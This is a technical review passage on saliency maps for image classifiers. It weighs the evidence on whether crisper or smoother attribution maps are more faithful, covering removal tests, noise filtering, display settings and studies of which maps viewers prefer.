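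Breadth doesn't fully explain the scores. On VGG-16, a third method, Score-CAM, had darker maps than Grad-CAM++ (average brightness of 20% against 26%) but a lower average drop (26.13% against 32.88%) and a much higher insertion score (47.00 against 36.60). Its deletion score was slightly worse. Score-CAM sets its weights by showing the network masked versions of the image, which is close to how these tests work, so it may have an advantage on them.

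A simple control could separate breadth from accuracy in the sign-language study. Researchers could keep the Grad-CAM++ map's ranking of pixels but replace its values with those from the Grad-CAM map, so that its highest-ranked pixel gets Grad-CAM's highest value, and so on down the ranking. Both maps would then have the same total brightness and differ only in where it falls. If Grad-CAM still had the lower average drop, its advantage would come from highlighting better pixels, not from showing more of them.

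### Other comparisons of crisp and diffuse maps

Akhtar and Jalwana (2023), in *Rethinking interpretation*, claim more broadly that methods aiming for more precise maps fail sanity checks much more often, but they give no count. They think this happens because such methods start from a known label and look for the pixels that best support it. A perfectly refined map would then suit an ideal classifier that is certain of the label, and might not describe the actual network. They suggest that a panda on a chair and a queen on a throne could get similar maps if their outlines are similar, although a network processes them very differently.

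Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM fit the claim because both produce sharp maps and did badly on the randomisation test. But both use a modified backward pass, which explains their failure without a general rule about precision. The plain gradient has equally fine resolution and passes the test. Jalwana also co-wrote the 2021 CAMERAS paper, which presented the method as both higher in resolution and "sanity preserving". The claim remains a hypothesis without a count of the methods that pass and fail at each level of precision.

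*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024), a large benchmark, offers a more direct comparison because it changes the crispness of maps from the same methods. It tested 17 methods with 20 scores on photographs, medical scans and three-dimensional shapes. Adding SmoothGrad's averaging made the maps notably less complex but did not substantially improve their faithfulness, although Hooker and colleagues had found that such averaging could help. Klein and colleagues chose the methods' settings by eye, as is common, but a further test of the five best methods suggested that reasonable changes to the settings did not affect their rankings much.

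*Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) found that a method combining SmoothGrad with Integrated Gradients was highly faithful. It also found that a method's settings can affect its faithfulness, so a comparison of methods may not hold under other settings.

Domeniconi and colleagues designed a method, RefineCAM, to sharpen maps. Maps from a network's early layers show fine detail but are noisy, while maps from late layers are coarse but depend more on the class. RefineCAM multiplies the maps from all these layers, so a pixel stays bright only if every layer highlights it. On ResNet-18, this raised the average ARCC score of Grad-CAM++ from 0.37 to 0.51. But it lowered the score of Guided Grad-CAM on all four networks and of Grad-CAM++ on one. Even the gains are weak evidence that the sharper maps are more faithful, because multiplying the maps tends to darken them and ARCC gives darker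 maps higher scores.

### Do the scores agree with one another?

Tomsett and colleagues applied ideas from psychological testing, where a useful test should give consistent results. They treated each of 10,000 test images as a judge that ranks several attribution methods and an edge detector by their scores. Krippendorff's alpha measures how far the judges agree:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

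Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means that every image gives the same ranking, and 0 means that the rankings are random. Values below 0.65 often count as unreliable. The highest value for any score was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 without the edge detector, whose rank varied less from image to image than the ranks of the real methods.

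In the study by Tomsett and colleagues, the average scores over all 10,000 images were very precise. A published average can therefore show which method does better overall, but it is little help in deciding which map to trust for the next image. The study covered only one network and one dataset, and Tomsett and colleagues present their results as evidence that scores can be unreliable.

Different scores also disagree about the same methods. Klein and colleagues checked whether scores that should measure the same property agreed better than random rankings would. On images, these scores beat that baseline in only about 27% of cases for gradient times input, DeepLIFT, Score-CAM and occlusion. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* reports that methods can do well on ROAR in one order of removal and badly in the other.

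The colour used to replace removed parts of an image can also change how a faithfulness score ranks saliency maps. Stassin and colleagues tried black, white and two kinds of random replacement. For one deletion score, some pairs of replacements gave rankings with a correlation below 0.2. For another score, which removes patches instead of pixels, the correlation stayed above 0.85. No faithfulness score put three useless maps (random noise, an edge detector and a blob in the middle of the image) at the bottom on every network and dataset.

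Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, compared explanations of a network that classified breast MRI scans as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. When they replaced patches with an extreme black value, the test barely distinguished the class-specific methods from random removal: the methods' deletion scores all lay between 0.346 and 0.358, and random removal scored 0.355. When they instead hid patches from the network's attention mechanism, so that the patches took no part in the computation, random removal scored 0.512, while Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout both scored 0.336.

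Grad-CAM was one of the two best methods, although its map of the malignant scan shown in the study was more diffuse than the other class-specific maps. Gradient Attention Rollout matched it on deletion and did slightly better over the first 30% of patches, but Grad-CAM did better on insertion. These results suggest that a diffuse map can be at least as faithful as a crisper one. They don't show that diffuseness helped, because the methods differ in many other ways and the network classified only 57% of the test scans correctly.

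Poolpol and colleagues also warn against comparing maps for a particular class with maps that don't depend on the class. Averaging Grad-CAM's maps over all classes worsened its deletion score from 0.336 to 0.475. Part of a method's advantage may therefore come from being given the class to explain.

### The missing correlation

No study seems to have measured $\rho$, the selection model's correlation between crispness and faithfulness across many variants of the same methods. The closest is by Stassin and colleagues, who correlated 14 scores, including the Gini index and several faithfulness scores, across nine methods and three useless maps. They found no significant correlation between sparsity and faithfulness. But with only twelve maps and a correction for testing many pairs, a rank correlation would have to be about 0.7 or stronger to be significant, so the study doesn't rule out a correlation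 of 0.3 in either direction.

The Gini index also doesn't depend on where the bright pixels are. Klein and colleagues noticed that Grad-CAM's clean blobs therefore count as more complex than scattered pixels on scores of this kind. A zero correlation between such a score and faithfulness is weak evidence about maps with clear outlines and few specks.

Song and colleagues found that the smoothness of the removed areas accounted for 82% to 95% of the variance in ROAR accuracy across the methods they compared, with smoother maps scoring better. They measured smoothness by total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so a low value means a smooth map. ROAR rewards solid shapes even when they are random, so the relationship may mostly reflect how the test works rather than show that fine detail strongly reduces faithfulness.

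The relationship between sharpness and faithfulness could also be positive for some methods and negative for others. When Suwal and colleagues deleted a network's smallest weights, the plain gradient's faithfulness peaked at about 20% deletion, within the range where its maps looked most focused. The faithfulness of Integrated Gradients peaked at moderate to heavy deletion, but from 50% onwards background noise began to return to both methods' maps. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) measured how faithfulness and complexity each correlated with how much maps helped people, but not how they correlated with each other. It found a weak and possibly negative relationship between faithfulness and usefulness.

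An experiment to measure $\rho$ would need to separate real errors in the maps from the biases of the tests. It could work as follows:

1. Train several networks on planted features of different shapes, some compact, some broad and some made of scattered dots, so that the right answer is not always crisp. Alter each part of the feature separately to confirm which parts the network uses.
2. Compute maps with several methods and many settings of each, including noise level, baseline, layer and amount of smoothing. Fix the settings in advance and keep every result.
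3. Measure sparsity, fine detail and the number of isolated specks separately, on the raw scores rather than the displayed pictures.
4. Measure faithfulness by comparison with the planted feature and by removal tests that use patches of the same size for every method.
5. Make random maps with the same sparsity and smoothness as each real map, and subtract their removal scores. The developers of FORGrad, a method that filters fine detail out of maps, used a related control on random maps.
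6. Calculate the correlation within each method first, and only then between methods.

The last step matters because the correlation across all maps and the correlation within a single method can have opposite signs. Suppose that smoothing makes every method more faithful, but the methods with the sharpest maps are the most faithful to begin with. Sharpness and faithfulness could then be positively correlated across all the maps, even though sharpening any one method's maps would make them less faithful.

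An experiment needs about 85 independent variants to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3. Neighbouring settings give similar maps, so this experiment would need more than 85 variants, spread over a wide range of settings.

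## When does removing noise make a map more faithful?

Some of the specks in a gradient map have little to do with what the network learned, and removing them should make the map more accurate. Others may show what the network responds to. Telling them apart requires knowing why gradient maps are noisy, and researchers have proposed several explanations.

### Where the noise comes from

One explanation for the noise is that it accurately reflects how the model works, a possibility Smilkov and colleagues allowed for. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues state in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) that ReLU networks sometimes rely on individual pixels. In that case, removing an isolated speck from the map removes correct information. They argue that methods such as Grad-CAM produce smooth maps by explaining a simpler substitute for the network, and they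 measure the resulting distortion, which they call the explanation gap.

Gradients may also fluctuate over tiny distances. ReLUs and max-pooling divide the space of possible images into many small regions, and the gradient can jump at every border. A function with one input shows why this matters:

$$f(x) = x + 0.1\sin(100x)$$

The function never differs from $x$ by more than 0.1, yet its gradient, $1 + 10\cos(100x)$, swings between −9 and 11. At $x = 0$ the gradient is 11. This is right for a tiny step, since raising $x$ by 0.001 raises the output by 0.011, but far too high for a step of 1, which raises the output by only 0.95. SmoothGrad with a noise level of 0.1 returns almost exactly 1, which is about right for the large step but far too low for the tiny one. Whether smoothing makes a map more faithful therefore depends on the size of the change the map is supposed to predict.

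In *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) interpret SmoothGrad as a convolution, a weighted average over neighbouring points. With enough noisy copies of the input, averaging the gradients gives the same result as averaging the network's scores and then taking the gradient. A SmoothGrad map is therefore an accurate gradient of a blurred version of the network rather than of the original network.

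Saturation, the problem Integrated Gradients was designed to fix, may also cause noise. When the class score has levelled off with respect to an important feature, the gradient there is close to zero, so weaker responses elsewhere stand out. Blurring the finished map can't recover the feature that the gradient missed.

Kim and colleagues, who developed RectGrad, objected that researchers had not rigorously tested these explanations before building new methods on them. They proposed that networks fail to filter out irrelevant features. If a patch of background produces a positive input to some ReLU in every layer, it can receive a gradient even if it hardly affects the decision. When they traced maps back through a network, background scores started small near the output and grew toward the input, because each layer multiplied them again.

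To show that gradients can highlight useless pixels, researchers replaced the upper left corner of every training image in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, with a 10 by 10 patch of random pixels. The same patch appeared in every image, so it carried no information about the class. The network's accuracy hardly changed, but its gradients on the patch were not zero, even on the inner 8 by 8 pixels, which the first layer's filters can cover without touching the rest of the photograph.

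Kim and colleagues conclude that gradient maps can be untruthful, but they warn that not all noise necessarily corresponds to irrelevant features. Their argument also has a gap. Suppose a linear model is trained on images where one pixel is always 0.5. Training doesn't force that pixel's weight to zero, because the weight only adds a constant to the output. If the weight is not zero, the gradient correctly shows that changing the pixel would change the output, even though the pixel is useless for the task. The network may be sensitive to the random patch in a similar way, and someone looking for ways to fool the network would want to know that.

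### Checkerboard patterns and FORGrad

Removing noise is best justified when the noise is a pattern created by the network's architecture. Many networks shrink their grids between layers, often by max-pooling, which sends the gradient back only to the largest value in each small block. This leaves regular gaps in the gradient.

Striding has a similar effect. A filter with a stride of 2 moves two pixels at a time, so some pixels only ever meet certain weights. Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) give the example of a uniform image and a 2 by 2 filter with the weights 1, 1, 1 and −1. If the output is the sum of the filter's results, one corner of the gradient is

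1, 1, 1, 1
1, −1, 1, −1
1, 1, 1, 1
1, −1, 1, −1

The grid is a correct gradient, since brightening a pixel marked −1 would lower the output. But it reflects how the filter moves rather than what is in the image.

*Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2024) found that such patterns account for much of the fine detail in gradient maps. Gradients from an untrained ResNet-50 had about as much high-frequency power as those from a trained one, so training was not the cause. Replacing max-pooling with average-pooling reduced this power considerably.

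The proposed remedy, FORGrad, applies a Fourier transform to the gradient, discards frequencies above a cut-off and transforms the rest back. For each network and attribution method, the researchers chose the cut-off that gave the highest insertion score minus deletion score on 1,280 photographs. They then measured the same score on 1,280 other photographs, first replacing removed pixels with a constant value and then with random noise. The table gives the results for ResNet-50; higher scores are better.

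| Method | Constant value: before | After | Random noise: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.32 |

With a constant replacement value, filtering made SmoothGrad better than Grad-CAM (0.31) and brought it close to RISE (0.41), a much slower method which works by masking the image. When the replacement changed, the plain gradient kept its gain, but SmoothGrad lost most of its improvement.

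Several other results suggest that the filter removes real noise. Filtered gradients predicted the effect of small changes to an image almost as well as unfiltered ones, and much better than shuffled gradients. Filtering the gradient before computing a SmoothGrad map also worked better than filtering the finished map (0.37 against 0.32), so the benefit does not come only from blurring the map. On a vision transformer, which has no max-pooling, filtering raised the plain gradient's score only from 0.09 to 0.10, as expected if the filter mainly removes noise caused by pooling and striding. Filtering sometimes lowered scores, as on a third network, ConvNeXt, where the score of Integrated Gradients fell from 0.11 to 0.07.

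Muzellec and colleagues also checked whether smoothness alone raises their score. They made 1,000 random smooth maps, each a single soft blob, and 1,000 rough maps by scattering the same pixels. The blobs scored −0.018 and the scattered pixels 0.041, compared with 0.189 for the plain gradient, so smoothness did not improve the score of maps that highlighted the wrong place.

This control doesn't test a smooth map that is in roughly the right place. If a noisy map is already brighter around a dog's head, blurring it will make the insertion test restore a solid piece of the head instead of scattered pixels, and the network may recognise the piece sooner. Consistent with this, when noise replaced the removed pixels, filtering raised the plain gradient's insertion score from 0.27 to 0.37 but made its deletion score slightly worse, from 0.08 to 0.09. A better control would compare the filtered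 map with random maps that have the same smoothness and the same rough location.

Tuning adds to the uncertainty. Muzellec and colleagues tuned FORGrad and tested it on different photographs, so it can't have succeeded by fitting peculiarities of the tuning images. But they used the same score in both steps, so it may have fitted the biases of that score. On µFidelity, which they did not use for tuning, filtering made almost no difference. The plain gradient went from 0.40 to 0.39 and SmoothGrad from 0.45 to 0.44. µFidelity removes random groups of pixels and checks whether the output drops more when the map gives those pixels more importance. Muzellec and colleagues explain the result by a bias towards rough maps, since scattered random pixels scored 0.31 and random blobs only 0.14. They may be right, but then the evidence for a gain in faithfulness comes mainly from the insertion and deletion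 scores.

FORGrad also can't repair a method that doesn't depend on what the network learned. Methods that failed the weight-randomisation test before filtering still failed it afterwards. Guided Backpropagation nevertheless scored higher than the plain gradient both before and after filtering.

Herdt and colleagues tried to remove the checkerboards at their source. They worked with maps from hidden layers, where the pattern is especially strong, and compared three approaches:

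- The backward fix averages the gradient over four copies shifted by up to one pixel, and leaves the network's predictions alone.
- The surrogate replaces the strided layers with smoother ones, trained to give the same output.
- The forward fix averages over shifted copies when the network makes its prediction, which changes the prediction itself.

The table compares DeepLIFT maps with those of the original networks. Total variation is the measure of roughness from the previous section.

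| Approach | Fall in total variation | Insertion score | Deletion score | ResNet-34 accuracy (originally 73.29%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | 10.5% | 2.14% better | 11.8% worse | 73.12% |
| Backward fix | 13.9% | 0.84% better | 16.2% worse | unchanged |
| Forward fix | 17.2% | 7.02% worse | 44.2% worse | 53.25% |

The smoothest maps had the worst scores, partly because the forward fix damaged the network. For the surrogate, Herdt and colleagues suggest that striding makes the original network rely on some pixels more than others, whereas the surrogate uses them more evenly. If so, part of the checkerboard accurately reflected the original network.

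### What removal tests found for SmoothGrad

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tested SmoothGrad with ROAR, their remove-and-retrain test. On three large photo datasets, SmoothGrad did worse than a random ranking of pixels. When applied to the plain gradient or Integrated Gradients, it also did worse than a single unsmoothed map from the same method, despite needing 15 times as much computation.

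Two close relatives of SmoothGrad far outperformed both the random ranking and single maps. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the gradient of each noisy copy before averaging, and VarGrad takes the variance across the copies. If $M_j$ is a pixel's gradient in copy $j$, the three methods are related by

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} M_j^2 = \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} M_j\Big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(M_j)$$

The left side is SmoothGrad-Squared, and the right side is VarGrad plus the square of SmoothGrad. Suppose one pixel has gradients of 5, −5, 5 and −5 in four noisy copies of the image, and another has a gradient of 1 in all four. SmoothGrad gives them scores of 0 and 1, SmoothGrad-Squared gives 25 and 1, and VarGrad gives 25 and 0. The first pixel's gradients cancel out as noise in SmoothGrad, but the other two methods rank it as the more important pixel.

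VarGrad contains only the fluctuation that SmoothGrad averages away. *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative* (2018) proves that, for smooth score functions, VarGrad depends only on how the gradient changes near the image, not on the gradient at the image. VarGrad's success in ROAR is therefore evidence that the fluctuation is partly informative. The fluctuation may mark the pixels that the network responds to in the most complicated way.

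The shape of the removed regions could also explain some of the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed more scattered pixels, and Song and colleagues later showed that ROAR favours solid shapes. Muzellec and colleagues' scores, which involve no retraining, give mixed support. SmoothGrad-Squared beat SmoothGrad by 0.36 to 0.23 when a constant value replaced the removed pixels, but not when noise replaced them (0.17 against 0.18).

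Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* that ROAR removes the pixels with the most positive scores first and leaves those with the most negative scores in place. A pixel can count against "cat" because it is even stronger evidence for "dog", and still help a retrained network recognise cats. Leaving such pixels in place keeps accuracy high, which makes a good map score badly. This probably explains why squaring a single map, without averaging, raised it from below the random ranking to slightly above it. Squaring keeps the order of the absolute values but moves strongly negative pixels to the top.

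Cai and colleagues therefore tested maps by keeping the highest-ranked pixels, or by removing pixels in order of absolute value, and retrained only the network's final layer. On two ImageNet networks, a combination of SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients did best. On one of them, a transformer, Integrated Gradients alone was barely distinguishable from a random ranking. Adding noise can thus improve a method that does poorly on its own, even though plain SmoothGrad did badly in ROAR. It is still unclear how much of the gain comes from the shape of the kept and removed areas.

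### Cleaner maps from a different model

Smilkov and colleagues also found that training a network on noisy images made its maps smoother, and that applying SmoothGrad as well made them smoother still. But training changes the network, so the smoother map no longer explains the original network.

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, studied adversarial training. For each training image, the procedure searches for the small change that most increases the network's error, then trains the network to classify the altered image correctly. They also tried a smoothing block, which blurs the activity of an early layer and adds the result to the original activity. The table gives their results for plain gradient maps on Fashion-MNIST.

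| Measure | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Accuracy under attack | 9.5% | 67.7% | 66.8% |
| Sparsity (Gini index) | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Output instability (lower is better) | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| Faithfulness (ROAD) | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 |

Adversarial training made the maps much sparser, but each map was about as faithful to its own network as before. The maps also became more stable when the researchers added random noise to the images. However, adversarial training increased output instability, which compares the change in a map with the change in the network's outputs. Smoothing reversed about two thirds of this increase, but almost none of it on CIFAR-10, where output instability was 2.33 with ordinary training, 2.55 with adversarial training, and 2.54 with adversarial training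 and smoothing.

Bhusal and colleagues then showed the plain gradient maps to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision, without saying which network each map came from. The students rated, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed that they trusted the model's classification based on the map. The average was 2.02 for ordinary training, 3.08 for adversarial training and 3.14 with smoothing added. In a side-by-side comparison, 58% chose the smoothed network's map as the easiest to understand, and some praised such maps for matching the object better.

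The students put more trust in the new networks, which were about ten percentage points less accurate on ordinary images. That could be reasonable if they cared about attacks, because the new networks resist them far better, but the maps contained no information about accuracy on ordinary images or under attack. The ratings are evidence that the maps look plausible to people, and they can't justify using the new network's map to explain the old network.

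### Training a network to give plausible maps

Explanation-guided learning goes further and makes the appearance of the map part of the training objective. A person marks the relevant part of each image, and training minimises

$$L = L_{\text{prediction}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{explanation}}$$

where the second term penalises maps that disagree with the marked area and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The hope is that a network whose maps highlight the right object will also rely on that object.

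Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested this by placing pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and adding shortcuts that often gave away the label. Each shortcut was a coloured square in a corner, a particular kind of background or a tint over the whole image. They compared penalties on the map with changes to the training images, such as showing the network only the clothing.

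Penalties on the map raised the share of importance inside the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average. They raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points on average when the shortcut no longer matched the label. Training on the clothing alone raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points, with smaller gains in plausibility. Neither approach reliably improved fidelity, which Dembinsky and colleagues measured with a removal test.

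In one case, the coloured square matched the label in 95% of the training images. At first, maps that highlighted the square were implausible but accurate. Training with all the objectives combined made the network rely more on the clothing and less on the square, and its maps shifted to the clothing too. But fidelity fell, apparently because the maps changed more than the network did. Dembinsky and colleagues interpret their results through Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good guide once people optimise it directly.

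### Conditions for cleaning

Noise is safest to remove when researchers know its source. To test whether a checkerboard pattern comes from training, they can make maps from an untrained network with the same architecture. If the same grid appears, training did not create it. Isolated specks with no known source may be real evidence of what the network relies on.

The right amount of filtering also depends on what the user wants to find out. In one of Muzellec and colleagues' examples, the best cut-off was 10 cycles per image. In a photograph 224 pixels wide, the narrowest stripes that survive such a filter are about 11 pixels wide. That would be enough detail to tell whether a classifier relies on a dog or on the grass, but the filter could hide a trigger only two or three pixels across. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) notes that smoothing can provably increase faithfulness under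 some assumptions, but that extreme smoothing produces a constant map, which explains nothing.

The test used to check whether cleaning made a map more faithful should have different biases from the test used to choose how much to clean. One option is to tune the filter on insertion and deletion tests, then change whole regions of new images by realistic amounts and check whether the cleaned map predicts the change in output better than the raw map does. If the cleaner map came from retraining the network, it is evidence only about the retrained network, so that network has to be the one in use.

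## What do display settings change, and which maps do viewers prefer?

An attribution method outputs signed numbers, which a display step turns into the picture the user sees. Faithfulness tests usually run on the numbers, so a method can do well on a removal test even if the display step hides most of its output.

### One set of scores, several pictures

One widely copied recipe comes from the SmoothGrad code. According to *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (2019), the recipe takes absolute values, adds up the three colour channels, caps scores at the 99th percentile, and rescales the result to run from 0 to 1. The order of the first two steps matters because a pixel with channel scores of 3, −3 and 0 gets a total of 6 if absolute values are taken first, but 0 if the channels are added first.

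The table shows how bright four pixels would look on a screen, where 0 is black and 255 is full brightness.

| Score | Positive only | Absolute value | Positive only, capped at 20 | Absolute value, capped at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 255 | 255 | 255 | 255 |
| 20 | 51 | 51 | 255 | 255 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 51 | 51 |
| −20 | 0 | 51 | 0 | 255 |

In the last column, the strongest evidence against the class looks exactly like the strongest evidence for it. The cap also changes how crisp the map is. The Gini index of the absolute values falls from 0.50 to 0.19, although the method's output is the same.

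Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions*, showed how a cap changes a real map. They used Integrated Gradients with a black baseline to explain why a network labelled a photograph "fireboat". They first displayed the positive scores on a linear scale, with the highest score set to 255. The picture highlighted the water jets on the left, but not the jets on the right or the structure of the boat. It looked much like a picture of only the 500 highest-scoring pixels, which accounted for 7.7% of the total attribution.

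The map looked so empty because a few scores were far larger than the rest. The researchers counted down from the highest-scoring pixel until they had covered 75% of the attribution. The highest score was about 25 times that of the last pixel counted, so that last pixel had a brightness of about 10, which a viewer can't distinguish from black. Capping the scores at the 99th percentile reduced the ratio to 5 and raised the pixel's brightness to about 50, which is visible. But the cap was about a fifth of the highest score, so two pixels could look equally bright even if one had five times the score of the other.

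Across 63 images, Integrated Gradients, gradient times input and Guided Backpropagation also produced a few very high scores and a long tail of low ones. In an image of about a million pixels, around 150,000 would have to be visible to show 80% of the attribution, but the linear display showed only about 500. An uncapped map can therefore look sparse even when the attribution is spread over many pixels.

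Anyone displaying a saliency map also has to decide how to show negative scores. Adebayo and colleagues displayed maps both as absolute values and in two colours, one for each sign. Sundararajan and colleagues found that negative scores often lie next to positive ones along the same edge, where they add clutter but little information. But sometimes a whole feature is negative because it counts against the predicted class. They recommend showing experts both signs first, and hiding the negative scores only if those scores prove mostly redundant.

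Scaling each map separately makes them hard to compare. If the highest score is 0.9 in one map and 0.009 in another, both peaks appear at full brightness. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* recommends one scale for a whole set of maps, based on the 99th percentile of all their scores so that a few outliers do not darken everything else.

The choice of colour scale can also affect comparisons between methods. *Explainable AI Algorithms for Vibration Data-based Fault Detection* (2022) used the same palette for all its maps, one in which equal steps in score look like equal steps in colour. But it adjusted the other settings for each method to make patterns as visible as possible. It used a linear scale capped at the 95th percentile for Grad-CAM and LIME, and a logarithmic scale for LRP to reduce visible noise. It left out negative values for Grad-CAM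 and LRP but not for LIME. Some of the visible differences between the methods could therefore come from the scales. For example, a score of 0.01 is a third of the way up a logarithmic scale from 0.001 to 1, but only 1% of the way up a linear scale from 0 to 1.

### Enlarging and tidying a map

Suppose that two neighbouring cells in Grad-CAM's small grid have scores of 0 and 8, and that each must fill four pixels of the photograph. Nearest-neighbour enlargement copies the scores, and bilinear enlargement blends them:

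0, 0, 0, 0, 8, 8, 8, 8

0, 0, 1, 3, 5, 7, 8, 8

The network produced only the 0 and the 8. Blending added the values in between, which make it look as if the network had computed a gradual change. *Winsor-CAM* (2025) notes that most Grad-CAM software uses bilinear enlargement by default because it looks more coherent, although the blocky version is closer to how the network computes. For a photograph 224 pixels wide and a 14 by 14 grid, each cell is 16 pixels wide, so a smooth boundary in the map is weak evidence of where importance ends within a cell.

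*F-CAM* (Belharbi, Sarraf and colleagues, 2021) argues that ordinary enlargement of a saliency map gives inaccurate boundaries because it ignores the colours and textures of objects. It instead trains an extra network to produce a full-resolution map, which locates objects much more accurately. However, a boundary that follows the colours in the photograph may be sharper than the classifier's own grid supports.

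Two standard operations tidy a map after enlargement. Closing fills small holes, and opening deletes small isolated spots. Take a row in which 1 marks a highlighted pixel:

0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0

Closing and then opening, each with a window three pixels wide, gives

0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0

The fourth pixel is now highlighted although the method gave it no importance, and the tenth is no longer highlighted. Since the row records only whether a pixel is highlighted, the tenth would lose its highlight even if it had the highest score in the image.

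Sundararajan and colleagues use these operations to draw outlines around important regions, leaving the photograph visible. They mark every pixel that has a nonzero score, group adjacent marked pixels into regions, keep the regions with the largest total attribution and draw their borders. They acknowledge that a network may rely on a texture that looks like noise, in which case tidying makes the picture less faithful, so they recommend a separate control that lets users see the map with and without tidying.

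### What five ophthalmologists preferred

Sundararajan and colleagues then tested their displays on doctors, using a network that graded diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, from photographs of the retina. Five board-certified ophthalmologists took part, and two assessed each image. They first graded the photograph without a map, then saw two displays of the same Integrated Gradients scores side by side, in random order, and chose the one that better supported their evaluation. They could also give reasons, such as a display missing important features or highlighting irrelevant ones, and say whether they had changed their diagnosis.

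| Comparison | Images | Preferred, about 2 to 1 | Main weakness of the preferred display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclipped or clipped | 87 | Unclipped | Missed important features more often |
| Clipped or outlines | 51 | Outlines | Missed important features more often |

The clipping was stronger than in the fireboat example. It capped scores at the 95th percentile, so 5% of the pixels had full brightness instead of 1%, and it set scores below the 30th percentile to zero. The doctors more often said the clipped display highlighted irrelevant features. Sundararajan and colleagues concluded that the clipping was probably too strong and suggested giving users a slider.

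Missed features were also the main reason for rejecting outlines. The doctors preferred the clipped map in 36 trials of the second comparison, and in 31 of those they said the outlines had missed something important. Opening may have removed small features before the outlines were drawn. When the outlines missed nothing, the doctors strongly preferred them for their clarity. There was no time to compare the outlines directly with the unclipped map.

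The preferences are less certain than the number of images suggests. The first comparison had 174 ratings, two per image. If these were independent, as the published confidence intervals assume, a 2 to 1 result would put the true preference for the unclipped map between about 60% and 74%. But each doctor gave about 35 ratings on average, and a doctor who likes uncluttered maps will probably like them on most images. If two ratings by the same doctor had a correlation of 0.2, the 174 ratings would be equivalent to only about 22 independent ones, and the range would widen to about 47% to 86%, which includes an even split. If each doctor counted as a single vote, even a unanimous result would have a 1 in 16 chance of occurring at random.

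A trial this small can show which display problems doctors notice and suggest settings for a larger trial, but it can't establish what ophthalmologists in general prefer. It also can't show which display was more faithful to the network, because nobody knew what the network relied on. The doctors had just graded the photograph, so they could judge the maps against the signs of disease they had found. The researchers chose a task in which doctors could readily find these signs, to reduce the risk of confirmation bias. They did not measure whether the maps improved diagnosis.

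"Irrelevant" is also ambiguous here. In one example, the clipped map highlighted a notch in the image that is not a sign of the disease. Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that certain cameras photographed more of certain kinds of case and that the network learned to use the notch as a clue. A doctor looking for help with a diagnosis would reasonably call the notch irrelevant, but it would be among the most important things to show someone checking the network.

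### Which maps do people like?

In both comparisons, the doctors preferred the display that showed less, but people do not always prefer sparser maps. In *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, Zhao, Li and Berger (2023) showed 90 people Grad-CAM maps as heatmaps, contour lines or solid masks, with each person seeing only one type. In each of 60 trials, participants saw nine versions of one map with different thresholds or colour ranges, and selected all those that captured the object in the photograph.

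Participants accepted more versions of a map when it extended well beyond the object (an average of 3.6 of nine) than when it covered only part of it (2.4). As the overlap between map and object increased, the number of accepted versions rose almost twice as fast for heatmaps and contours as for masks. One participant accepted six of nine heatmaps of a polar bear, while another accepted only three of nine masks made from the same scores. Viewers can discount the dim areas around an object in a heatmap, but a mask shows those areas as either fully important or not important at all.

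Participants were also less likely to accept contours and masks when the scores were spread over a complicated pattern. Viewers may therefore like a simple map even when it is too broad. Participants were asked only whether the map fitted the object, so all these judgements concern plausibility.

*ShapBPT* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2026) offers more direct evidence that people like crisp maps. Its method merges neighbouring pixels of similar colour into regions, hides combinations of regions and measures the effect on the network's output. Twenty graduate students ranked its maps against three others for each of four photographs. ShapBPT came first in 51% of the 80 rankings and Grad-CAM in 33%, but ShapBPT's lead over Grad-CAM and LIME fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The students said they liked its "clear and crisp presentation", with little noise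 or blur.

Rashid and colleagues concluded that these preferences support adopting ShapBPT as the default method for similar tasks. Its good results on removal tests are a better reason to use it. The students weren't asked to predict anything about the network, so their rankings are not evidence that they understood it. The sharp edges they liked come largely from the photograph, because the method builds its regions from colour and shape before it uses the network. The network's responses then determine which regions the method divides further and how bright they are.

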